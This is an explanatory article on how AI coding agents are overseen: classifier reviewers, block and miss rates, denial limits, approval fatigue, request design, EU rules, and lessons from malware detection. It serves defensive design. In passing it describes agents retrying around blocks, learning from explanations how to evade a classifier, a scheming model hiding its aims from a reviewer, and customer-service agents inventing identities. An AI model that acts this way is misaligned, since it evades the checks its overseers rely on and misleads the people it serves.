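| OpenAI Auto-review | 7.2% | 1.0% | 0.4% of reviewed actions |
| Cursor | A small share | About 4% | About 7% of chats |
| Kiro | About 30% | Under 1% | About 2% of reviewed actions |

These block rates don't measure errors. A reviewer that blocks 4% of actions may be more cautious than one that blocks 1%, or it may receive riskier actions because the sandbox and allow rules have already handled the easy ones. Cursor and Kiro published no miss rates with these figures.

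*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that treats "unsure" differently. Fixed rules first give each action a risk score between 0 and 1. Low scores pass, high scores fail, and a model labels the rest safe, uncertain or unsafe. For uncertain cases, the model then considers whether the action more likely came from the user's request or from planted instructions. This avoids interrupting the user, but the system never asks the one person who knows what the request meant.

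I think Kiro's third answer is the better design when a person is available. It suits the cases auto mode most often got wrong, where an action was clearly dangerous but it was unclear whether the user had consented to it. But it helps only if the model detects its own uncertainty. A model that has already treated "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push may be quite confident, and then it won't refer the decision to the person.

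### After a block

A session can continue after a block. If every block ended the session, long jobs would rarely finish. Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 harmless requests has about a 55% chance of at least one false block, assuming the errors are independent.

OpenAI returns the reviewer's explanation to the agent and tells it not to seek the same outcome through a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of denials.

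Auto mode also gave reasons at first, but in most sessions the agent now gets only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". An explanation helps an agent correct its plan. But it could also show an agent under an attacker's influence how to get past the classifier, much as Cohen's virus writer could keep editing a program until the scanner passed it. A useful compromise might be to name the rule the action broke without describing what would have satisfied it.

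Retrying also gives a harmful action more chances to get through. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a reviewer that blocks an action once will probably block a similar one, but the risk still grows with each attempt. The vendors therefore limit repeated denials.

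- Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and goes back to asking the user.
- Codex ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews.
- Kiro goes back to asking after three steps in a row with a blocked action, and shows the reason in the prompt.

A limit on consecutive denials alone would be easy to evade, because a single approved action resets the count. The longer counts catch an agent that mixes harmless requests with blocked ones, but an agent denied once in every six reviews would never reach Codex's limit.

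If nobody is there to answer, auto mode can't fall back on asking for approval. Anthropic's March design ended the run at that point, but Anthropic now lets the agent keep working without the blocked action. This avoids losing hours of good work to a few false blocks, but it also means the run no longer ends when an agent keeps trying blocked actions. For an unattended job that can reach live systems, the older behaviour seems safer.

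In Codex, users can also overrule the reviewer by approving a denied action for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

A reviewer can also fail to answer. Claude Code denies the action in that case, and Kiro asks the user. Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't show the action was unsafe.

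### Hard denials

Most of auto mode's block rules are soft, meaning that the user can override them by asking for the action. Anthropic sets out the order in which the classifier applies its rules:

1. A hard denial blocks the action whatever the user has said.
2. A soft denial blocks it provisionally.
3. A listed exception can clear a soft denial.
4. The user's own message can clear any remaining soft denial, but only if it directly and specifically describes the action.

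Migrating a live database triggers a soft denial. The user could probably clear it by asking the agent to "apply the pending migration to the live customer database", but not by asking it to "release the new version". The only hard denial among the defaults covers data exfiltration, or sending code or secrets somewhere they shouldn't go. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally to do that.

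Even the classifier's hard denials are written rules that a model has to interpret. They determine what happens once the model recognises a violation, but they don't guarantee that it will recognise one. In the March tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks, many of which were disguised. Stricter wording about consent would not by itself help the classifier detect a disguise.

For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends deny rules in the harness's permission settings. The harness applies these before it consults the classifier, and nothing the user or agent writes can override them. But the rules match patterns in the text of a command, so they can miss variations. Anthropic notes that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses a push with an option between those two words. Important prohibitions should therefore also be enforced outside the harness. For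 example, an agent that has no password for the live database can't run a migration on it, however it words the command.

According to Kiro's *Permissions*, the model reviewer handles only actions that no rule covers. Among the rules, a denial overrides a requirement to ask the person, which overrides a standing permission. Some denials are fixed in the software, including the denial of any write to Kiro's own permission files.

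A prohibition that the user types into the conversation is weaker than any of these. Auto mode's classifier will enforce "don't push", but it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and that message can be lost when a long session is compressed to save space.

### The cost of checking on long tasks

Vendors report that agents usually recover from a block. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for two small open models, with 20 billion and 9 billion parameters. The agents handled airline and retail customer-service tasks that required them to confirm a customer's identity and get consent before making changes. The study compared a plain agent with two versions in which the same model also planned each step and checked each action. One checker received the company's rules, and the other relied on general instructions.

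With the larger model, the checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions on the retail tasks. But in every setting, agents completed fewer than 6% of tasks without breaking a rule. Success after a block ranged from about 21% on simpler tasks to almost zero on complex retail ones, depending on how strictly one counts success. On the retail tasks, raising the conversation limit from 15 turns to 30 increased the larger model's overall success only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it further had no effect.

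The rate of safe success was between 0% and 2.6% even without the checks, so they didn't cause the low rate. Many of the plain agents' apparent successes relied on made-up details. When one customer didn't want to share identifying information, the agent tried "John Doe" and the postcode 12345, and the system accepted them. Blocking a guess like that stops a violation, but the agent still needs to get the real information from the customer.

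The 94% interception rate is also hard to reconcile with the study's audit, which found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of the same model's retail conversations. The audit included conversations without a checker, but these were only a third of the total. The checker and the audit probably tested for different things, so the interception rate is weak evidence of how much harm got through. The harness also accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked conversations.

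The cost of this design is clearer, since the versions with checks used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers usually charge. Some of the extra tokens went to planning, and the checker reviewed every action. A tiered policy would cost less because most actions skip the review. Stronger agents should also recover from denials more often. In LeanGuard's customer-service tests, denials that came with a reason barely reduced task success.

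The study still shows that a team should measure how often the agent completes its jobs safely, as well as how many actions the reviewer blocks. If a reviewer stops nine harmful actions and the agent then abandons all nine jobs, the harm is prevented, but users may switch the reviewer off because the work is unfinished.

### What the vendors don't promise

None of the four vendors presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* calls the feature a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary. Kiro's reviewer doesn't limit what a command can reach once it runs, so Amazon advises users to keep their deny rules and turn on the sandbox. At OpenAI, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to provide deterministic guarantees.

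They also warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. Auto mode can also miss harm that looks harmless, since a series of acceptable actions can serve a purpose that none of them reveals. Anthropic regards monitoring the agent's reasoning as a complement to reviewing its actions. Monitoring may catch a bad intention behind actions that look fine, while the reviewer can stop a harmful action even if the agent has concealed its reasons.

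A reviewer that defers to the user also offers little protection when the user's instruction is the problem. *Ajar* (2026) reports one outside test in which auto mode allowed every call when the instruction came from the user's message. This largely follows from the design, but the reviewer may also treat text that users paste into a prompt without reading as their own instructions.

A reviewer with a 17% miss rate is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all prompts, but Anthropic wrote in March that it is arguably a step backward for someone who reads every request carefully. By August the company had evidence that few people read that carefully, since auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The web service's migration is one of those changes,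 so it should go to the developer even when the request is specific enough to get past auto mode's soft denial.

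## Asking a person so that the answer means something

The developer who receives the migration request may read it closely or click "approve" while busy with something else, and the harness gets the same answer either way. Several studies from 2026 tried to find out which is more common and what kinds of requests people handle well.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users were approving 97% of its permission prompts by August 2026, up from the 93% the company reported in March. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click through by reflex. It also accepts that most of the prompts were probably for safe commands, and a careful person would approve nearly all of those too.

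Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. Someone who judges every request correctly has an approval rate of 99%, and someone who approves them all without reading has a rate of 100%. Real users also refuse requests for unrelated reasons, such as a change of mind, and those refusals could easily hide a difference of one percentage point. To measure attention, an experimenter therefore has to plant requests that people ought to refuse and count how many of those they refuse.

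### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic ran such an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

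The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the remaining cases can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a person had also checked every command that auto mode allowed, the two together would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. People stopped about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only about 5% of those it missed. People therefore tended to miss the same commands as the model, so human review may do little to catch the model's mistakes.

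Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but the testers who clicked fastest may also have seen the most prompts, in which case the later figure comes from a less careful group. Fatigue can't account for most of the misses, because testers approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

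There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to a developer at work. Anthropic sells auto mode and published the result in the post announcing auto mode as the default. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so it was fairly reasonable for them to approve quickly and get through the session. The published comparison also gives no false-block rate for either side, and any reviewer can catch more by blocking more. Most importantly, a clearly dangerous command tests whether a reviewer recognises danger, but many of auto mode's own misses were about whether the user had consented, which the user already knows.

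Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent did something, without being explicitly asked, that was about as serious as deleting rows from a live database. These users were working on their own projects, so a lack of stakes doesn't explain the gap. But they weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and the two groups may have differed in their habits and tasks.

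A smaller trial had a similar result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises Ting Yan's experiment, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some were asked to approve each action, some relied on a model reviewer, and some wrote their own rules in advance. The self-written rules blocked the least overreach. Participants had set most of those rules to "ask", and when asked, people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

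### What developers report about their own habits

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%, a gap that could be due to chance). Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do so than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to check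 because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

Developers who inspected diffs, which list the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or live database changes without careful review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

These survey results are self-reported and can't establish causes. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible, so the 61% measures habit rather than error.

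Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the point of using an agent. Yet 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the performance of Anthropic's testers, even allowing for the different setting.

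People do ration their attention. In the same survey, 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at anything unexpected. That is a good strategy only if they can tell from the request what kind of action it is. In one of the workspaces described earlier, `make clean` deleted the source code, but the command doesn't look like a request to do that.

### What size of decision to ask about

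Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

The fact that people reject plans doesn't show that they catch dangerous ones. Rejecting a plan takes little effort, and someone may do it only because they want the agent to use a different library. To measure how many people notice harmful steps, someone would need to plant them in plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

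Still, there is good reason to expect users to judge plans better than commands. Judging a plan means deciding whether the agent has understood the job, and the user knows more about the job than anyone else. To judge a shell command, the user has to predict what a program will do, which is difficult even for software designed to do it. The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues fits this explanation. Asked why they intervened while an agent was working, 65% of developers said that it had misunderstood the task and 51% that it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found a similar division of labour, with people making most of the decisions about what to do and Claude making most of the decisions about how to do it.

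A policy should therefore have the agent ask people about purpose and consequences, and leave most questions about individual commands to the sandbox and the model reviewer. For the web-service release, the agent could ask at the start whether the release includes the database migration and whether the migration may delete anything. It should ask again just before the live change, because the final migration may differ from the approved plan.

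When a person makes a larger decision, the agent can steer it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial of this that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data with Claude Code and recommended whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advisory programme. During the analysis, each person made four choices between two defensible methods, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. A coin flip decided which method the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that method, and the participants didn't know about the coin flip.

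They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Following it was reasonable, since both options were defensible and the agent was useful. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese press report on the trial, puts the rate of serious errors at 6% with the agent and 55% without it. The trial was small, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Even so, the effect on the four choices is very large. If someone has heard only the agent's case, their approval is weak evidence of what they would have decided alone.

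The researchers suggest that agents present the best case for both sides, or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may be the weaker option, because participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed than when it agreed.

### Two requests for the same migration

Suppose the pending migration adds a column to the customer table and also deletes a table of old addresses. A poor request might look like this:

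> The agent wants to run `npm run db:release`. This applies pending database changes so that the new version can start. Allow?
> Yes / Yes, and don't ask again / No

The developer can't tell from this which database the command will change or that it deletes anything. The only explanation comes from the agent, and one of the buttons would also approve every later migration. A better request could contain the following (the details are invented).

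| Part | What the developer sees |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Apply migration 42 to the live customer database? |
| Why you are being asked | You asked to "release the new version", which may or may not include database changes. |
| Target | `customers-live` (address supplied by the deployment system, not by the agent) |
| Effect | Adds an empty column to `customers`. Deletes the table `old_addresses`, with 18,412 rows. |
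| Rehearsal | Ran on a copy in 41 seconds. No other table lost rows. |
| Way back | The 03:00 backup contains the table. Restoring the whole database would lose today's orders. |
| Reason to refuse | The version now running still reads `old_addresses`. |
| Agent's reason | The new code doesn't use `old_addresses`. |
| Answers | Add the column only / Apply everything once / Leave the live database alone |
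| No answer by 16:00 | The migration does not run, and the release waits. |

The deletion is the only hard part of the decision, and the release doesn't need it yet. The developer can add the column now and delete the table after the old version has shut down. A yes-or-no question about the whole script would have hidden that option.

The harness should supply as many of these facts as it can, since the agent may be wrong about the target. The reason to refuse could come from a fixed check or from a second model instructed to argue against the action. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) similarly suggests that an assistant doing data analysis should state its judgement calls and why a competent analyst might choose differently.

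Showing the reviewer how to undo an action follows advice from Salerno and colleagues, who found that people care about whether they can undo an action as well as what type of action it is. The display also needs care, and UK AISI's *Tool Approval* explains how Inspect, the institute's software for testing AI models, lets a tool's author decide how its calls appear to a reviewer, for instance by laying out a long command as readable code. If the display code crashes, Inspect rejects the call, so the reviewer never has to approve a call from a substitute view.

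None of these studies shows that better requests lead people to better decisions. Effects reports greatly reduced false blocks by CAPER's reviewer, but that reviewer is a model. People who read diffs report reviewing more closely, but Wu, Wermke and colleagues list the benefit of previews for people as a hypothesis to test. People may also not finish reading a long request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The table above would be excessive for a command that lists files, and it would lose its effect if developers saw one every few minutes.

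### Exactly what the person has approved

An approval should cover one action with fixed details. Inspect enforces this for outside agents that use tools on the host machine. A tool runs only if the model proposed the call, only once per proposal, and only with the approved arguments. If an approver changes the arguments, the agent may run only the changed call.

Exact arguments aren't always enough, because the command `npm run db:release` stays the same even if the agent rewrites the migration file after the developer has approved it. The harness should therefore record a hash (a fingerprint) of the file, compare it just before execution, and ask the developer again if the file has changed. It should also ask again if the database's structure has changed since the rehearsal, or if so much time has passed that the backup and row counts in the request are out of date.

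An approval may take minutes or days to arrive. OpenAI's guide for agent developers, *Guardrails and human review*, describes how to save a paused run and resume it after the decision. For sensitive security work, it advises denying the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable. The migration should have the same default, because a busy developer's silence isn't consent. The agent should also pause at a point where refusal is safe. If the new version goes live before the column it needs exists, refusing the migration breaks the service, so the developer is under pressure to approve it.

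A refusal can be as ambiguous as an approval. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, Codex stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was respecting the refusals or getting around them. The researchers recommend separate answers for "don't do this" and "don't try to achieve this". In the migration request, "Leave the live database alone" is the second kind of answer, and the harness should enforce it by withdrawing the agent's access to that database for the rest of the task.

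### Who should answer, and how often

Judging the migration may take two people. The developer who asked for the release knows what the request meant, and whoever looks after the database knows whether anything else uses the old table and whether the backup works. In a small company they may be the same person, but in a larger one the approval prompt often goes to whoever started the agent, who may know nothing about the database. A person who can't judge the action needs a way to pass it on, such as the "escalate" decision in Inspect's approval rules. The approver also needs the authority to refuse, even if that delays the release.

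Seniority is a poor substitute for this knowledge. In the October trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably made people less likely to follow the agent.

None of the studies gives a safe number of requests per day. The fall after 50 prompts is a reason to stay far below that in one session, but the low rate among fresh testers means a small number doesn't guarantee attention. People who get too many requests also find ways to avoid them. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had turned off all prompts at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

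The earlier tiers can make requests for approval rare. Kiro's figures work out to about 158 requests per 1,000 tool calls before it had a model reviewer and about six afterwards, though the two numbers come from different samples. If the reviewer filters well, a larger share of the remaining requests will be for actions that a person should refuse. But people who see few requests may lose practice at judging them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the less often an automated system fails, the less able people are to catch the failures that remain.

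People's attention will probably become scarcer as agents do more of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

Requiring a second approver doesn't solve the attention problem. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands independently, together they would catch about 25%. In practice they would probably do worse, because each may assume the other has read the request. A second approver is worth the delay only when the action is hard to reverse and affects many people, and when that approver brings separate knowledge or protects against a careless or compromised first approver. Deleting the old address table might qualify if it held the only copy of the data. The developer would then confirm the purpose,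 and the database's owner would confirm the target and the backup, each without seeing the other's answer. Adding an empty column would not need a second approver.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit, education and critical infrastructure. It would usually cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that releases an ordinary web service.

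The article requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
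- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

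Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and a prompt before every action wouldn't necessarily satisfy it. If the people answering catch about one dangerous command in seven, their oversight is hard to call effective. The October trial also suggests that warning people about automation bias in a training course may do little, since most participants left the agent's influence out of their explanations.

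Under the original Act, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on new dates in May 2026. Under that agreement, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. Providers planning around these dates should confirm them in the consolidated text of the Act.

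## Ordering the checks: lessons from malware detection

Antivirus software faces much the same routing problem as a tiered policy. When a new program arrives on a computer, the software has to let it run, hold it for a closer look or block it. Most programs are harmless, the thorough checks take minutes, and few people can do the hardest checks. Microsoft has published the order in which its antivirus product, Defender, runs checks, along with timings from real attacks.

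### How Defender orders its checks

Defender starts with small machine-learning models and fixed rules on the user's computer. These settle the vast majority of files, and Microsoft says they respond in milliseconds. If a file looks suspicious but the local checks are inconclusive, the computer sends a description of it to Microsoft's servers. The description includes the file's name, size and hash, and its behaviour in a brief simulated run.

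The servers run larger models, about 30 of them in parallel as of Microsoft (2018). They also have records of where else a file has appeared, which a single computer lacks. Keeping these models on a server also helps because an attacker can test new malware against a local model repeatedly in private, but has to contact Microsoft to test it against the server models.

If the description isn't enough, the computer locks the file and uploads a copy, and other models examine its full contents. The servers also run the copy in a sandbox, a step the industry calls detonation, and record the files it changes, the programs it interferes with and the addresses it contacts. Expert analysts take apart some of the files that automated systems can't classify.

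Microsoft (2017) timed the first three layers on a new variant of Spora, ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment) disguised as a browser font. The local checks flagged it as suspicious and stopped it from running. The servers responded to the description in 312 milliseconds and requested a copy, which took about two seconds to upload. Five seconds later they had classified the file as malware, and the computer removed it a second after that.

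| Layer | Time | What passes onward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local models and rules | Milliseconds | Suspicious files without a clear verdict |
| Cloud lookup of the file's description | 312 milliseconds for Spora | Files that need a full copy |
| Analysis of the uploaded copy | About 7 seconds for Spora, including the upload | Files that score too low to block |
| Sandbox run | At most 14 minutes for Bad Rabbit, described below | Files that still have no verdict |
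| Human analysts | No published figure | Nothing |

Microsoft says that standard updates to its malware definitions can take hours to prepare and deliver. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook reports that PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, closed 66% of its malware reports within four hours in 2025 and 92% within 24 hours, which gives a rough idea of how long people take.

### Why cheap checks usually go first

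Suppose check A uses *a* units of resources and settles a share *p* of the cases it receives, while check B uses *b* units and settles a share *q*. If those shares are the same in either order, running A first uses *a* + (1 − *p*)*b* units per case on average, and running B first uses *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*. A should therefore go first when *a*/*p* is smaller than *b*/*q*. A check that uses few resources but settles almost nothing can belong after one that uses more and settles nearly everything.

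Kiro's permission rules, for example, settle about 70% of actions without the model reviewer. If a rule takes a millisecond and a review takes a second, checking the rules first takes an average of about 0.3 seconds per action, compared with about one second if the reviewer goes first.

The formula doesn't account for mistakes. When an early check settles a case wrongly, no later check can correct it. Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRIAGE-CPG* that the two kinds of mistake have different consequences in malware analysis. A harmless file sent for further analysis creates some extra work, but malware cleared as harmless leaves the queue, and probably nobody will look at it again. So a check should be able to clear cases only if its clearances are reliable, however little work it takes to run. A check with unreliable clearances can still block cases or pass them on.

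A sandbox run is much better at showing that a file is malicious than at showing that it is safe. If a program encrypts a folder of documents during the run, that is strong evidence of malware. If it does nothing, it may be harmless, but it may also have detected the sandbox, be waiting for the analysis to end, or need a reply from an offline server. Running unknown malware also requires a secure environment, which is expensive to maintain.

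### Bad Rabbit and the ten-second hold

On 24 October 2017, a Defender user in St Petersburg downloaded what looked like an update to Flash, a browser add-on. It was Bad Rabbit, newly released ransomware. Microsoft (2017) describes how the file moved through Defender's layers of checks.

1. At 11:17, the local scan found the file suspicious and sent a description to the servers.
2. Several models also found it suspicious, but not enough to block it. The servers told the computer to lock the file and upload a copy.
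3. Within seconds, a model that examined the copy gave an 81.6% probability that it was malware. Defender's default threshold for blocking was 90%, so it let the file run.
4. The servers ran the copy in a sandbox. A model that used the recorded behaviour as well as the file's contents put the probability at 90.7%, just over the threshold.
5. At 11:31, another user, in Ukraine, downloaded the same file, and Defender blocked it immediately.

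Nine people had run the ransomware by then. The sandbox may have finished well before 11:31, which is only the time of the next download.

Defender made two decisions about Bad Rabbit. It had to decide within seconds whether a user could open the file, because the user was waiting. It could take longer to decide how to treat the file from then on, and could revise that decision as evidence came in. The later decision protected only the tenth user and those after.

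Most outbreaks don't get that far. In February 2018, a local model flagged a new version of the Emotet malware on the first computer it reached. The cloud models confirmed from the file's description that it was malware and sent the computer a command to block it. Over the next half hour, the campaign targeted more than a thousand potential victims, and Defender protected all of them in the same way. The slower analysis mainly identified the malware's family.

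Holding a file makes the user wait, and most held files will be harmless, so Defender limits how many files it holds and for how long. According to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*, Defender checks only files from the internet this way. The default hold is 10 seconds, administrators can add up to 50 more, and the file runs if no verdict arrives in time.

After Bad Rabbit, Microsoft suggested that cautious organisations could lower the blocking threshold or lengthen the hold. A lower threshold would have saved the first victim but also blocked more harmless files. A longer hold would have helped only if the sandbox had produced its result within a minute, and Microsoft doesn't say whether it did.

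An agent's harness can use a stricter default than Defender's because the agent can often work on something else while one action waits. If an action is still uncertain after the time limit, the harness can send it to a sandbox or a person.

### What a false block can cost

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a routine update that caused its software to misidentify svchost.exe, a core Windows file, as a virus. Microsoft (2010) warned its customers that Windows XP machines went into a loop of restarts when the software quarantined the file. Early estimates of the number of machines affected started at 30,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs*.

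Affected machines lost their network connection, which made the mistake hard to reverse even though the file was still in quarantine and McAfee soon released a correction. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that McAfee's central management tool, which companies used to distribute updates, had probably spread the faulty one faster and then couldn't reach those machines to undo it.

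Blocking is therefore not always safe. A company that sends one set of deny rules to every agent could make the same kind of mistake. For example, a rule that blocks all pushes would also block the push that would correct it. The company needs a way to withdraw a rule without relying on anything the rule can block.

Even harmless false alarms can make a check useless if somebody has to review them. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed one academic and two people who had built or run malware scanning for PyPI. PyPI had introduced a scanner in 2020 and disabled it two years later.

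PyPI's administrators considered a false-positive rate of 0.01% too high. They wanted at most 0.001% for a scan that runs after publication, and even less for one that holds a package back. PyPI received about 20,000 releases a week, so a rate of 0.01% would mean about two false alarms a week. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. At a minute each, the 20 or so packages that PyPI was already removing every week used up all of that time, leaving none for false alarms.

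The three scanners that Vu and colleagues tested flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages. At 15%, reviewing a week's alerts would take about 50 hours. When the scanners scanned all the Python code in a package, they flagged popular harmless packages more often than malicious ones.

Scanners have improved a great deal since then. *MalGuard* (2025) describes one that flagged 144 of 64,348 new packages, and 113 of those 144 were malicious. Its false-positive rate was about 0.05%, but the test doesn't show how much malware the scanner missed.

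Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, report both missed malware and false alarms. At a setting meant for PyPI, their detector found 43% of the malicious packages and raised about two false alarms a day. They calculate that reviewing these false alarms would take 15 minutes a week, which is within the administrators' limit. However, confirming the real malware brings the total to about 33 minutes. A company that scans only the packages it uses can choose a much more sensitive setting. In a trial at one company, a setting that had found about 91% of malicious packages in the public data raised 1.2 false alarms a day.

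PyPI also made its blocks easier to undo. Administrators used to respond to malware mainly by deleting the whole project, which was more or less irreversible. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) introduced a hold that stops people from installing a project but lets an administrator restore it. In the first few months, administrators quarantined about 140 projects and restored one. A mistaken quarantine does less damage than a mistaken deletion, so PyPI could plan to quarantine projects automatically in response to credible reports.

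The hold still comes after publication, so users can download malware before the hold begins. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers added password-stealing code to LiteLLM, a popular package. PyPI quarantined it 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, by which time people and automated systems had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI recommends that developers set their tools to ignore versions newer than, for example, three days. Comparing dates takes almost no computation. The wait gives other people time to find the malware, but it also postpones urgent security fixes, so some update tools exempt those.

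### AI systems that analyse malware

Until recently, only people could do the last step in this sequence, taking apart a program that the automated checks couldn't classify. In August 2025, Microsoft announced Project Ire, an AI agent that attempts this step (*Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*). Ordinary tools first identify the file's type and structure and map how control passes between its parts. A language model then examines the program function by function, using sandboxes and decompilers, which turn a finished program back into something like source code. It records the evidence for each conclusion, and a separate validator checks the final report against that record.

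The validator matters because a fluent report can contain unsupported claims. In one case, Project Ire correctly identified a tool that shuts down antivirus software but misread one of the tool's functions as a defence against analysis. The validator flagged that claim as unsupported.

Microsoft reports precision, the share of flagged files that really are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious files that the system flags.

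| Test | Precision | Recall | Harmless files flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public set of Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files awaiting expert review | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The second test is closer to the job of a last layer, because no other automated system at Microsoft had been able to classify those files. The three rates imply that about 55% of the files were malicious. If so, Project Ire flagged about 650 files, around 70 of them wrongly, and left about 3,350 unflagged, roughly half of which were malware.

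At that performance, a flag from Project Ire is useful evidence that a file is malicious, but the absence of a flag is almost no evidence that it is safe, so the other 3,350 files would still have needed an analyst. Microsoft has since reported more cases in which Project Ire's evidence was strong enough to justify automatic blocking. The company's *Project Ire* page says the system will become part of Defender but gives no newer error rates for the hard files.

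Sava and colleagues gave eight more recent models a third option, escalating a file for deeper analysis. Each model read about 40 selected functions from a program's decompiled code, out of an average of 1,000, without running the program. The best one flagged 65% of the malware, escalated 12% and wrongly cleared 23%. It cleared 94% of the harmless files. The test left out files on which antivirus products disagreed, so an analyst's real queue would probably be harder.

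The models had identical instructions and limits, but some escalated far more than others. A team that replaces its model reviewer therefore changes its policy, even if the written rules stay the same, and should measure the error rates again.

### Where the comparison fails

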